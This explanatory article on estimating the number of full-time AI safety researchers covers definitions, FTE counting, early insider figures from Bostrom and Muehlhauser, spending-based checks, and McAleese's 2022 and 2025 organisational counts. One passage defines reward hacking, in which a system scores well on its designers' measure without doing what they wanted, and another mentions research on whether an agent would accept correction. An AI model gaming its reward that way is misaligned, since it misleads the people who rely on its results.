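# How many people work full-time on AI safety, and how they are counted

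## What counts as a full-time AI safety researcher

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People do this work in universities, AI companies, government institutes and charities, and some work alone. Since 2014, people in and around the field have published estimates of its size, ranging from about five people to a few thousand. Part of that range is due to growth, and much of the rest comes from differences over which work counts as AI safety and which workers to include.

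Most of the counts were made to judge neglectedness, meaning how little effort a problem receives, which is used as a guide to how much one more worker would add. The first people to work on a problem tend to take the most promising tasks, so a newcomer to a field of a hundred can expect to add more than a newcomer to a field of a hundred thousand. In a simple model where total progress grows with the logarithm of the number of workers, one more worker's contribution is inversely proportional to the number already there, so a count ten times too low makes that contribution look ten times too large. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, for example, used the estimate in Hilton (2023), *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, to support its judgement that the problem is highly neglected.

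### Narrow and broad definitions

In the narrow sense, AI safety means work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which is the risk that very capable systems cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future from humanity. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who were both concerned about this risk. Yudkowsky coined the name "friendly AI" for advanced AI that reliably benefits people. Bostrom wrote about how to control what a superintelligent system does, which he called the "control problem".

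The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is also prominent in the same history. It turned the philosophical worry into five technical problems. Two are about how a system pursues its goal. It may cause damage as a side effect, or it may engage in "reward hacking", scoring well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they wanted. The other three are how to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily check, how to let it explore without doing harm, and how to keep it reliable when conditions differ from those in training. Researchers can study all five in present-day systems, so a person can spend a career on them without holding any view about extinction. It is already unclear whether a narrow count should include that person.

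The broad sense of AI safety covers harms of every size. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on biased hiring software, privacy and misinformation. It excludes research on whether a government may legitimately use an algorithm to make decisions, or on how AI might help people flourish, because such research concerns ethics but does not aim to reduce harm.

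Broad definitions also differ from one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose advisers were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction. It defines security separately, as resilience to technical interference such as a cyberattack or a leak of the underlying source code. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to avoiding unintended harm. A researcher who tries to stop criminals from using a chatbot to write malware therefore works on safety only under the first definition.

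The field's boundaries can also change from year to year. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as well as the dangers of the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They weren't trying to count researchers, but anyone who used the two editions to decide whom to count would have dropped bias and privacy researchers in 2026.

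*AI Safety for Everyone*, a literature review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), gives some idea of how much more work the broad sense covers than the narrow one. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, and sorted the 383 papers they kept after reading by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, where systems go wrong because their data contain errors or unusual cases. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI agent would accept correction from its operators and is much closer to Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's concerns. These proportions are a poor guide to the workforce, because the search looked for words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which favours research on noisy data, and left out the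 online forums where much of the narrow work appears. Still, a count that uses the broad sense includes a large body of engineering research that a narrow count would leave out.

Some work falls between the two senses. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) separates the safety of present-day systems from "existential safety" and describes how they overlap. A method that makes current systems safer may also work on much more powerful ones and so reduce existential risk, or it may fail on them and leave people with a false sense of security. Anyone deciding whether the method's inventor belongs in a narrow count therefore has to make a forecast about technology that does not exist yet.

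Asking researchers would not settle which definition to use. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that people in the field often endorse the broad definition when they state one but apply the narrow one in practice, treating work on bias or misinformation as marginal. They think this is a mistake and argue that the field should adopt the broad definition in practice too, partly because the boundary affects whom governments regard as experts. Their argument is about how to organise a discipline, and a count meant to measure effort on existential risk has to use the narrow definition whether or not they are right. Otherwise, a thousand specialists in noisy data would make the problem look well staffed.

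### Technical and non-technical work

Technical AI safety is machine-learning, mathematical or conceptual research on making AI systems safe. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, try to understand what happens inside neural networks, or work out in theory how an agent with a given goal would behave. Non-technical AI safety is work on policy, governance, strategy and advocacy aimed at reducing the same risks. It includes drafting rules for AI developers and lobbying for those rules.

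The word "conceptual" puts some philosophers on the technical side, including people who never train a model. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a narrower view, on which AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems and estimates how likely they are. On that view, much of the theoretical work about advanced AI does not use the field's methods and so falls outside it, as do many governance proposals.

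The line between technical safety research and policy work is also unclear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, covers technical research and excludes AI policy research. Yet its priorities include shared reporting of AI incidents, agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk, and the screening of commercial orders for synthetic DNA. A specialist in any of these could reasonably be counted as technical or non-technical. Non-technical totals also tend to be less certain than technical ones because the same staff at a policy institute may write one report on catastrophic risk and the next on copyright.

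Casper and Mindermann also describe technical safety research as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Some work does both. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's list of influential safety papers includes one on training language models with human feedback to follow instructions. That technique gives developers more control over a model, and it also helped turn language models into commercial products. Whether an engineer who applies it every day counts as a safety researcher depends on whether the person counting looks at the technique or at the employer's reason for using it.

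### Headcount and full-time equivalents

A headcount is the number of individual people who do some work on a subject, whatever share of their time they give it. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is a unit of labour equal to one person working full-time, so two researchers at half time make one FTE. UNESCO's *Goal 9*, the technical notes to a United Nations indicator of researchers per million inhabitants, gives the formula that official statistics use:

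FTE = hours actually spent on research and development in a period ÷ hours conventionally worked in that period

The period is usually a calendar year, which matters for people who work for only part of it. A fellow who spends twelve weeks on a full-time research programme contributes 12/52, or about 0.23, FTE. A headcount taken during the programme would count the fellow as one person, while one taken a month after it ends might not count them at all.

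A count of full-time researchers also needs a threshold for "full-time". *Personell (R&D)*, from the Basque statistics office Eustat, defines full-time researchers as people who spend at least 90% of the working day on research and development, and part-time researchers as those who spend between roughly 10% and 90%. By that standard many professors are part-time researchers, because they also teach and sit on committees. People who count AI safety researchers usually use a looser definition. They count a professor whose research is all about safety as full-time, even though half of the professor's hours might go to other work.

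### Who is a researcher

Governments have counted scientists for decades, and their main reference is the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), which counts researchers, technicians and other supporting staff separately. Eurostat (2026), the EU's statistical office, uses the manual's definition of researchers as professionals who conceive or create new knowledge, products or methods, or who manage the projects concerned. Under this definition, the head of a safety team is a researcher even if others run all the experiments. A wider category, "R&D personnel", adds administrators, technicians and clerical staff who directly support the research, but excludes staff such as canteen workers and security guards.

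Nobody has surveyed employers to count AI safety researchers by these rules, and the people who estimate the field's size mostly use their own. Engineers are the hardest group to classify. UNESCO's notes include developing software and operational methods in researchers' work, so an engineer who builds tools for safety experiments would count. It is less clear whether an engineer who maintains computing systems shared by safety and product teams would. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes counting the AI researchers at leading companies team by team, and excluding staff who build products on top of existing AI systems. Such counts would help, although a team's name does not always match its work.

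It is also unclear whether to count students and trainees. Doctoral students often do much of the hands-on research in a university group, and including them can double or triple its size. The OECD manual discusses doctoral and master's students separately, partly for this reason. Someone taking an introductory course in AI safety is not yet a researcher, but a fellow on a three-month programme may produce a publishable paper while still learning. Estimates differ in whom they include. Hilton, for example, left out people who were still building skills and included engineers who worked directly on safety.

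Independent researchers live on grants or savings, so they don't appear on any employer's staff list. Searching forums and papers for their names will find some of them, but may also double-count people already included under an institution. Official statistics have a similar problem. Eurostat warns that some countries leave external contributors out of their headcounts, which makes comparisons between countries less reliable, even though they all follow the same manual.

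### One group, four totals

The choice of counting rule can change the total considerably. For example, a hypothetical university group has ten members. Two do safety research full-time, four split their time equally between safety and other machine-learning research, three work only on general machine learning, and one is an administrator.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| People who work full-time on safety | 2 | 2 |
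| FTE of safety research | 2 + (4 × 0.5) | 4 |
| Headcount of people who do any safety research | 2 + 4 | 6 |
| Everyone in the group | 2 + 4 + 3 + 1 | 10 |

All four totals are correct, and the largest is five times the smallest. A counter who knows the group well might arrive at 2 or 4, while one who has only its website, headed "AI safety lab", might well count 10. If support staff count in proportion to the research they support, the administrator adds about 0.4, because four-ninths of the researchers' time goes to safety, and the FTE total rises to 4.4. If the three general researchers turn out to study noisy data, the broad definition gives 7 FTE and a headcount of 9.

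The same rules would give 200, 400, 600 or 1,000 people across a hundred identical groups. Real groups differ, and no one has a complete list of them, so most totals for the field are at least partly Fermi estimates, which are rough figures made by multiplying or adding several guesses. For example, a guess of 100 groups, with ten members each and 40% of their combined time spent on safety, gives 400 FTE. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but if each of the three guesses were too high by a factor of two, the true figure would be 50 FTE.

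Estimators often express this uncertainty as a 90% confidence interval, a range they believe has a 90% chance of containing the true number. These ranges usually come from personal judgement rather than a random sample, so a narrow interval may mean that the estimator has good information or is simply confident.

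## Estimates by people in the field, from Bostrom's six in 2014 onward

The earliest estimates came from people who could name most of the researchers they were counting. In figures given to journalists in 2014, Nick Bostrom estimated about six people, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran a research charity in Berkeley, estimated about five. Insiders kept offering such figures until at least 2022, usually in a sentence or two and without a list of names.

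### Bostrom's six

Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a group at Oxford University that studied threats to humanity's survival. He gave his figure to James Pallister, a journalist writing about Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*. Bostrom said the number of people working on the control problem was hard to estimate exactly, but was "probably about six". Later in the article, Pallister left out the "probably about" and called them "these half dozen researchers".

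The Oxford Martin School, the part of the university to which FHI belonged, keeps a copy of the article that doesn't show when or where it was first published. Its contents suggest that it dates from the second half of 2014 or soon after. Pallister had read *Superintelligence*, which was still awaiting publication in April 2014 (Beckstead, 2014, *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*). Pallister also describes the researcher Daniel Dewey as working at FHI, and the donation that funded Dewey's fellowship ran only until the summer of 2015.

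Bostrom didn't say that the six worked full-time, and he didn't mention friendly AI. Anyone who cites his remark as a count of full-time friendly AI researchers is adding both conditions. Going by his remark alone, the six could include a professor who spent one day a week on the problem.

His statements the following year better indicate whom he would have counted. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), he told the grant-maker that it would be more useful for new AI researchers to know the safety literature and develop ideas informed by it than for established researchers to "rebrand" their existing work as AI safety. So he would probably have left out computer scientists whose work on reliable software happened to be relevant. He gave no headcount, but he said the safety field was so much smaller than the field developing AI that adding 100 talented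 people to each would reduce existential risk on balance.

He made a similar point in the same month to The Register (2015), a technology news site. He said that more research on the control problem looked like the most helpful thing to fund, because it was hard to see how "three extra people" could make a material difference to world peace. Three more people would have enlarged a field of six by half. To explain the low number, Bostrom told Pallister that many academics had stayed away from the subject because it attracted "crackpots or crazies".

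### Muehlhauser's five

The second figure appeared in the *Financial Times*, where Richard Waters reported that Muehlhauser had said only five people in the world were working on how to keep very advanced AI friendly. Muehlhauser was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had worked on the problem for longer than almost anyone else. He wrote on MIRI's blog that he had said "something kind of like this", then explained what he meant.

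Muehlhauser reached his estimate of five by adding up the time of everyone he knew of who was explicitly doing technical research on how to ensure that an AI smarter than humans has a positive impact "even as it radically improves itself". Most of the total came from four people: Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares at MIRI, and Stuart Armstrong at Oxford. He counted most of each person's full-time labour, and added much smaller fractions for people who did this research on the side, such as MIRI's unpaid research associates.

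Muehlhauser's five was a count of what official statistics call full-time equivalents (FTE), but Waters's readers would have taken it for a headcount. Muehlhauser didn't publish the fractions of time people worked, but with plausible ones the headcount could be far higher than five. If the four main researchers each gave 80% of their time, they supplied 3.2 FTE, and the other 1.8 came from people working on the side. At 10% each, that would take 18 people, for a headcount of 22. If the four gave 90% and the others 20%, the headcount would be 11.

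Muehlhauser added that there were "many, many more researchers" in three groups he had left out. One was people doing non-technical work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans across most intellectual tasks. This excluded much of FHI's work, since its researchers mostly wrote about strategy and how AGI might arrive. Another was people doing technical work on the safety of existing or near-future systems. This group was probably the largest of the three, because it includes research on making ordinary machine learning reliable, which makes up much of the field if the field is defined broadly.

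Muehlhauser excluded the remaining group, who did occasional technical work on AGI safety, because they had "very different conceptions" from his of what a positive impact is, or of what it means for a system to improve itself radically. Leaving them out is harder to justify, since they were trying to make very advanced AI safe by technical means. His own understanding of the problem was close to MIRI's research programme, and three of the four people he named worked there. A machine-learning researcher who spent one day a week on the subject, but had another theory of how advanced AI might go wrong, could have been left out of his count of five.

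Bostrom's six and Muehlhauser's five confirm each other as independent estimates only if Bostrom was thinking of nearly the same small group, and there is some reason to doubt that he was. Pallister presents Dewey as someone who left a job at Google to work on the control problem with Bostrom, so Dewey is presumably one of the six, but Muehlhauser didn't name him. Adding Dewey and Bostrom himself to Muehlhauser's four gives six, which may be how Bostrom reached his number or may be a coincidence.

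A slightly wider definition would have produced a larger total. In April 2014 Beckstead, who worked at FHI, recorded its main achievements and credited six people with recent progress in research on AI risks: Bostrom, Armstrong, Dewey, Anders Sandberg, Carl Shulman and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Only Armstrong is also among Muehlhauser's four, so the two lists together contain nine people. Adding FHI's nine staff researchers and four active research associates to the three at MIRI gives 16, excluding MIRI's associates and non-technical staff. This overstates the number of people working on AI, because FHI also studied subjects such as population ethics and systemic risk.

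Other organizations would have added little. The new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was still raising money to begin research, and its three founders all had other full-time jobs. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the project, was increasing his time there from 30% to 80%. Split jobs like his are one reason people later disagreed about how many had worked on AI risk even in 2015.

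### What the spending shows

These recollections can be checked against budgets. Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, added up the spending of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. Where an organisation also did other work, he estimated the share of its spending that went to AI safety. His total for 2014 was $1.75 million, almost all of it split roughly evenly between MIRI and FHI. The total rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016.

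The 2014 total fits what others reported. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each. Beckstead's notes give £700,000 for FHI, or nearly $1.2 million at the notes' exchange rate. The two full budgets together came to a little over $2 million, and Farquhar's lower figure makes sense if he excluded FHI's work on other risks.

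Estimating the number of people from spending requires assuming what one researcher costs, and there are three reasonable figures. FHI put the cost at about £77,000 ($128,000) a year, including travel, conferences and a share of administration. MIRI had a budget of $1.75 million in 2016 and seven research fellows at the end of that year, or $250,000 per fellow, which is high because the budget also paid for everything else MIRI did. For companies, Farquhar assumed $300,000 per researcher, including overheads and computing.

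| Assumed cost of one researcher for a year | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $128,000 (FHI's figure) | 14 | 26 | 51 |
| $250,000 (MIRI's 2016 budget divided by its research fellows) | 7 | 13 | 26 |
| $300,000 (Farquhar's assumption for companies) | 6 | 11 | 22 |

The bottom row matches Bostrom's six for 2014 only by coincidence, since hardly any of that year's money went to companies. A better estimate divides each organization's half of the 2014 total by its own cost per researcher. FHI's half, about $875,000, would pay for seven researchers. MIRI's half would pay for three or four at $250,000 each, if its costs in 2014 were similar to those two years later. Muehlhauser named three people at MIRI, so the spending supports his figure for technical research. That figure mostly leaves out FHI's seven, since Farquhar describes FHI's output as strategy "with limited technical work".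 Together, the two halves would pay for ten or eleven researchers, about twice the number that either Bostrom or Muehlhauser gave.

Farquhar also estimated the number of technical researchers at the end of 2016. MIRI still had the largest group, with its seven fellows. Google DeepMind probably had three to four FTE, most of whom had arrived in the last weeks of the year. Farquhar based this figure on what he had heard about hiring, which the company had not confirmed. He put OpenAI and Google Brain, another Google research group, at 0.5 to 1.5 FTE, apparently each. The four groups together then had 11 to 14 technical researchers.

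Those 11 to 14 were only part of the field in 2016. More than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme by then. Many were university groups with new grants from the Future of Life Institute, a charity distributing $10 million from Elon Musk. Farquhar gave no headcount for them. The table's range of 22 to 51 researchers seems reasonable for the whole field, which would include strategy researchers as well as technical ones. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, later gave a figure of about 30 researchers for 2017, which also fits that range.

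Spending nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016, but the number of people probably grew more slowly. Several key researchers moved from MIRI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI during those years. Farquhar noted that a lightly funded charity researcher who takes a job at OpenAI costs roughly ten times as much in his model. He assumed a cost of $300,000 for the new job, so one such move adds about $270,000 to the field's spending, as much as two new researchers at FHI would, without adding a researcher.

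Farquhar's record also misses some of the same work as Bostrom's and Muehlhauser's estimates. He included projects that described themselves as AI safety or that people in the field pointed out to him. He left out people who worked on near-term AI policy, and computer scientists who worked on software verification or the transparency of algorithms for reasons other than AI safety. His spending figures are therefore useful for checking whether an insider's number is plausible for the self-described field, but not for measuring relevant work outside it.

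### Later figures, 2017 to 2022

By 2017 there were too many people to list by name, and estimators gave round numbers instead. *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (Wiblin, 2017), an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing a career, estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working directly on the problem it describes. The guide covered strategy and policy as well as technical research, so its figure includes more kinds of work than Muehlhauser's.

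It is also an upper limit, and the true number could have been much lower. Wiblin expected spending of $9 million in 2017. That would pay for about 70 people at FHI's cost per researcher, or 36 at MIRI's. He also said that even at a research organisation, around half the staff do other essential work, such as managing projects and running events. If his total included them, there may have been fewer than 50 researchers. Todd's estimate of 30 for the same year is consistent with that.

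*The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, an article on the news site Vox, gives a figure of about 50 people working full-time on technical AI safety. People usually date the figure to 2020, but it may be older. The EA Handbook, a set of readings for the effective altruism movement, posted the article in November 2020 with a link dated 21 December 2018. Vox may have revised the text in between, so the figure could describe either year.

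The difference matters to anyone who uses the number to measure growth. Todd thought the field had grown from about 30 researchers in 2017 to about 100 in 2022, which is 27% a year. At that rate it would have had 38 in 2018 and 62 in 2020. Fifty falls between these, and since it and Todd's two figures are all rough, either date is possible.

Todd's estimate of 100 for 2022 came from a Twitter thread in which he argued against the idea that AI safety already had enough people. He estimated that there were about ten research groups with about ten researchers each. This Fermi estimate has only two inputs, and small changes in them matter. For example, fifteen groups of twelve would make 180. It also leaves out people who aren't in a group, such as independent researchers and many doctoral students.

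Another insider estimate from 2022 was somewhat higher. *Even more early career EAs should try AI safety technical research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum meant to persuade more people to do technical safety research, put the number doing it full-time at only 100 to 200. Todd soon raised his own estimate to 300 technical researchers, which he thought more likely to be too high than too low. He wrote that his thread had been off the top of his head and had missed the last year of growth.

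The field can't have tripled between the two statements. Todd had looked at the question again, and by then someone else had counted the researchers at each organisation and also arrived at about 300. Todd was well informed and had no reason to mislead anyone, yet by his own later judgement his first estimate was off by a factor of three, which gives some idea of how precise these figures are. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* later gave a much larger figure, a few thousand people, but it covers everyone focused on the most important challenges from AI, not only technical researchers.

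### How reliable insiders are

Insiders' estimates are most accurate when the group is small and they can say exactly who belongs to it. Muehlhauser knew roughly how much of Yudkowsky's week went to research and which of MIRI's associates were active, which an outsider could not have learned from a staff page. His count of five was probably close for technical work on self-improving AI in 2014. People like him also know which researchers have changed jobs and which projects exist only on paper, so anyone making a later count can make it more reliable by asking them for corrections.

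Counts from memory are usually too low, because people are more likely to overlook a researcher they have never met than to invent one. Muehlhauser acknowledged this by limiting his five to people "that I know of". Most of them were in Oxford or Berkeley, and a doctoral student working alone on the same questions in Beijing or São Paulo might have gone unnoticed for years. The problem gets worse as a field grows beyond the number of people anyone could remember. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated about 1,100 full-time equivalents, technical and non-technical, and readers still named organisations that its author had never come across.

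Several of the early figures also draw on the same few people. For his 2017 guide, Wiblin spoke to Bostrom, who had given the figure of six, to Soares, who was one of Muehlhauser's five, and to Dewey. Farquhar thanked Dewey for help with his spending record. The field had only a few dozen people, so there was hardly anyone else to ask, but the overlap makes agreement between these sources weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones. Someone Bostrom and Dewey had never heard of could easily be missing from all of them.

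Most of these people also had a reason to mention a low number. Muehlhauser compared his "handful" with the thousands of people working on climate change, and argued that talented people should move from climate change to AI safety. Wiblin and Todd gave career advice and thought too few people were choosing AI safety. This motive doesn't make the figures wrong, since a person may believe a problem is neglected because the number is low, and then repeat the number to persuade others. But it does make a narrow definition attractive, and it gives the speaker little reason to look for researchers who were missed.

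Definitions tend to get lost when a figure is repeated. Muehlhauser's estimate appeared in the *Financial Times* without any mention of technical work, fractions of people or the limits of his knowledge, and we know about these qualifications only because he wrote a correction. Bostrom published no such correction, so we can only guess whom he had in mind. Muehlhauser's figure is easier to check because he named the four people who made up most of it.

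## Counts made organisation by organisation

By 2022 the field was too large for anyone to count from memory, so Stephen McAleese listed the organisations that work on AI safety, estimated how many people at each one do so, and added up the results. He called this an organisational estimate. A reader who knows one of the organisations can look up its row and dispute it, which nobody could do with Bostrom's six. McAleese's first count, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, came to about 400 people, including about 300 technical researchers. Todd's revised estimate matched the figure for technical researchers. In September 2025 McAleese repeated the count in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* and arrived at about 1,100 people.

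### The 2022 count

McAleese used the narrow definition of AI safety, so he left out work on self-driving cars and biased software. He called everyone, including engineers and analysts, who worked on existential risk from AI a researcher. He said he was counting only full-time researchers, but he measured them in full-time equivalents (FTEs).

He used four kinds of source to count the people at each organisation. He most trusted web pages that listed all of an organisation's researchers, then the word of people who worked there. Where he had neither, he counted the people who had written safety papers from DeepMind and OpenAI, and posts on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers publish AI safety work. He trusted LinkedIn's employee figures least.

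McAleese gave each organisation a best estimate, a lower and an upper bound, which he meant as a 95% confidence interval, and a note of how confident he was. He estimated that Redwood Research, a small safety charity, had 12 researchers, with bounds of 10 and 20 and high confidence. For Anthropic he estimated 15, with bounds of 5 and 40 and low confidence.

| 2022 | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
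| Technical | 277 | 99–558 |
| Non-technical | 86 | 41–203 |
| Total | 363 | 140–761 |

He rounded these to 300, 100 and 400, which raised the total by 37 people, or 10%. This was somewhat reasonable, since he thought he had probably missed some organisations, but 363 is a better baseline for measuring growth.

The largest row, at 80 people, was labelled "other" and didn't describe an organisation. In an earlier version, McAleese used a rough count of Alignment Forum authors to cover independent researchers. A reader pointed out that at least four of that year's eight leading authors worked for organisations that already had their own rows. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months and kept about 80 who didn't work anywhere else on his list. They included independent researchers, people on training programmes, and master's and doctoral students. This removed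 most of the double-counting but didn't show how much time each person spent on safety, because someone with another job can also write a forum post. McAleese set the bounds for this row at 15 and 150.

McAleese found non-technical work harder to count. His first total was 93, but a reader who knew several of the groups thought 55 was closer. They disagreed most about the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The reader had heard that well under ten of its researchers focused on safety. McAleese kept his estimate of ten because he saw a core group of about five, another 20 to 30 people around them, and more than 20 publications that year, about half of them on AI governance. They mostly agreed about who worked at CSET but differed on how much of a national-security think tank's work to count as AI safety. McAleese lowered his estimates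 for several other organisations and removed two that seemed to have no full-time researchers, while additions elsewhere brought the total to 86.

### What happens when the bounds are added

McAleese's range for technical researchers, 99 to 558, was made by adding up the lower bounds of all 22 rows in the technical table, then doing the same with the upper bounds. Although each row has a 95% interval, the resulting range is not a 95% interval for the total. If the errors in different rows are unrelated, the chance that the true numbers for two given rows both fall below their lower bounds is 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600, and the chance that all 22 do is practically zero.

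For unrelated errors, a better method is to square the distance from each best estimate to its bound, add the squares and take the square root:

Distance below the total = √(65² + 20² + 15² + …) ≈ 74

Distance above the total = √(70² + 25² + 40² + …) ≈ 97

This gives a range of roughly 200 to 375. The first number in each line comes from the "other" row, which contributes more than half of each sum of squares. Better information about the 80 people in that row would have narrowed the range more than perfect staff lists from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

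The errors were probably related, though. The same person filled in every row using the same idea of what counts as safety work, so if he was too generous with one university group, he was probably too generous with others. Errors in the same direction add up instead of cancelling. In the extreme case, where every row is off by the same degree in the same direction, adding the bounds is correct. The right range for the organisations on the list is therefore somewhere between 200–375 and 99–558.

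Neither range allows for organisations that McAleese never found. Leaving one out is equivalent to estimating its headcount as zero with no uncertainty, so these omissions can only lower the total.

### The 2025 count

For the later count, McAleese used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool that runs many searches and writes up the results, to look for organisations. He also had data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. He then looked through the organisations' staff pages, LinkedIn and published work himself, and settled on a number for each that he called "an intuitive guess".

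The original post counted 620 active technical FTEs and 489 non-technical ones. McAleese later corrected these to 604 and 500, the totals used here. The corrected totals cover 70 technical organisations, of which 67 were still active, and 49 non-technical ones. The corrected post still contains the original non-technical table, with 45 organisations and 489 FTEs, so calculations from its individual rows have to use 489 as the total.

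More than half of the technical organisations had five FTEs or fewer. The six largest were the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, METR, Google DeepMind, Apart Research and Goodfire. Together they had 210 FTEs, over a third of the active total. McAleese based the company figures partly on published research agendas. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 in the table.

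McAleese gave no lower or upper bounds this time. Many of the numbers are evidently guesses, because 62 of the 114 rows in the two tables are multiples of five, and exact staff counts would give closer to one in five. Rounding has little effect on the total if it goes up as often as down, but it makes a difference of two or three people between organisations meaningless.

The scope was also wider than in 2022. McAleese told a reader that the technical list covered various risks, including misuse, and not only the risk that AI systems pursue the wrong goals. The non-technical list now included campaign groups such as PauseAI, and nine advocacy organisations together had 79 FTEs. The largest non-technical entry, at 50 FTEs, was the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for AI models. Some of its staff are officials who apply regulations, and whether they count as safety researchers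 depends on how broadly one defines "research".

### Errors that readers found

The table in the original post had two rows for Apart Research, which runs research events for newcomers. One row listed 10 FTEs and the other 40. A reader asked whether one was for the core team and the other for volunteers. McAleese replied that it was a mistake, and the corrected table has one row with 30. Apart had four researchers in the 2022 count. Much of the apparent growth from four to 30 may come from a different decision about whether to count volunteers and event participants.

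The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, had 10 FTEs in the table. A member of the centre commented on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* that the real number was about 18, even after excluding people on its website who didn't work on safety. McAleese had given the centre 25 in 2022, when he counted its graduate students and interns as full-time researchers. A reader comparing his two figures would conclude that CHAI had lost more than half its staff in three years.

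Other errors made the total too high. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge objected to the count of 25 FTEs there, because the centre also works on ethics and the humanities. Perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the governance of very advanced AI, which would make about six FTEs. The same researcher expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. McAleese said he had guessed the share of safety work at each organisation and may have guessed too high in some cases.

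Readers also named organisations McAleese had missed, including Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations. The member of CHAI thought Chinese research groups were missing, including some that called themselves AI safety groups. McAleese's technical table listed one Chinese group, at Peking University. The member also argued that the post measured the number of people at AI safety organisations, since many academics do safety research without calling it that. McAleese agreed.

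The corrections for which readers gave numbers partly cancel out. CHAI's would add eight FTEs and DeepMind's at least ten, while the Leverhulme Centre's would remove about 19. The missing organisations are not offset in this way, because no one identified an equal number that should be removed. The 2025 total is therefore more likely to be too low than too high by its own definition, although a narrow definition would remove much of the non-technical half.

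### How much of the growth came from a longer list

The 2025 tables contain about 730 more FTEs than the 2022 ones. Some of that increase comes from organisations that already existed in 2022 but weren't on McAleese's list. The tables give founding years, so readers can separate these from organisations founded later.

| | Technical | Non-technical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 count | 278 | 86 | 364 |
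| "Other" rows, dropped in 2025 | −80 | −10 | −90 |
| Change at organisations on the 2022 list | +25 | +90 | +115 |
| Organisations that existed by 2022 but weren't on the list | +143 | +128 | +271 |
| Organisations that started after 2022 | +238 | +195 | +433 |
| 2025 count | 604 | 489 | 1,093 |

The technical rows for 2022 add up to 278, one more than McAleese's printed total. The change at organisations on the 2022 list accounts for closures, such as FHI's in 2024. Two groups with unclear histories count as already on the 2022 list: a Carnegie Mellon lab that appears in 2025 under the name of its director, Vincent Conitzer, and a Prague group listed in the later table as founded in 2023.

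On the non-technical side, 13 organisations in the 2025 table dated from 2022 or earlier but were missing from the 2022 non-technical list. They had 128 FTEs in 2025. The largest were The Future Society with 18, the AI Objectives Institute with 16, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute with 15 each. One of the 13, the Center for AI Safety, was on the 2022 technical list, and the sum without it is 123. With or without it, about a quarter of the non-technical FTEs in the 2025 table belong to organisations that McAleese could have counted three years earlier.

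He may have left some of them out on purpose. The AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute work largely on how AI affects society today, which his 2022 definition excluded, so the longer list includes them because its definition is broader. He had probably not found others, such as the AI safety group Concordia AI in Beijing.

Across both kinds of work, the older organisations account for 271 of the 729 added FTEs, or 37%. Wider inclusion explains at most that share of the increase, because the 271 FTEs are 2025 staff and many of these organisations must have grown since 2022. If they already had all 271 in 2022, that year's total should have been 635, and the field grew by a factor of 1.7 in three years. If they had half as many, which is only a guess, the 2022 total should have been about 500. In that case, the field grew by a factor of 2.2, or 30% a year, and wider inclusion explains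 about a fifth of the increase. The raw tables show growth by a factor of three, or 44% a year.

The missing "other" rows have the opposite effect. McAleese counted 90 people outside listed organisations in 2022, and the 2025 tables have no equivalent apart from rows for two individuals, though independent researchers and unaffiliated students surely still existed. Some of the 90 had also moved into the tables, since MATS trainees were counted under "other" in 2022 and MATS had its own row, with 20 FTEs, in 2025. The correction for wider inclusion on the technical side is therefore smaller than 143, and could be as small as 63 if all 80 people in the technical "other" row reappeared under older organisations.

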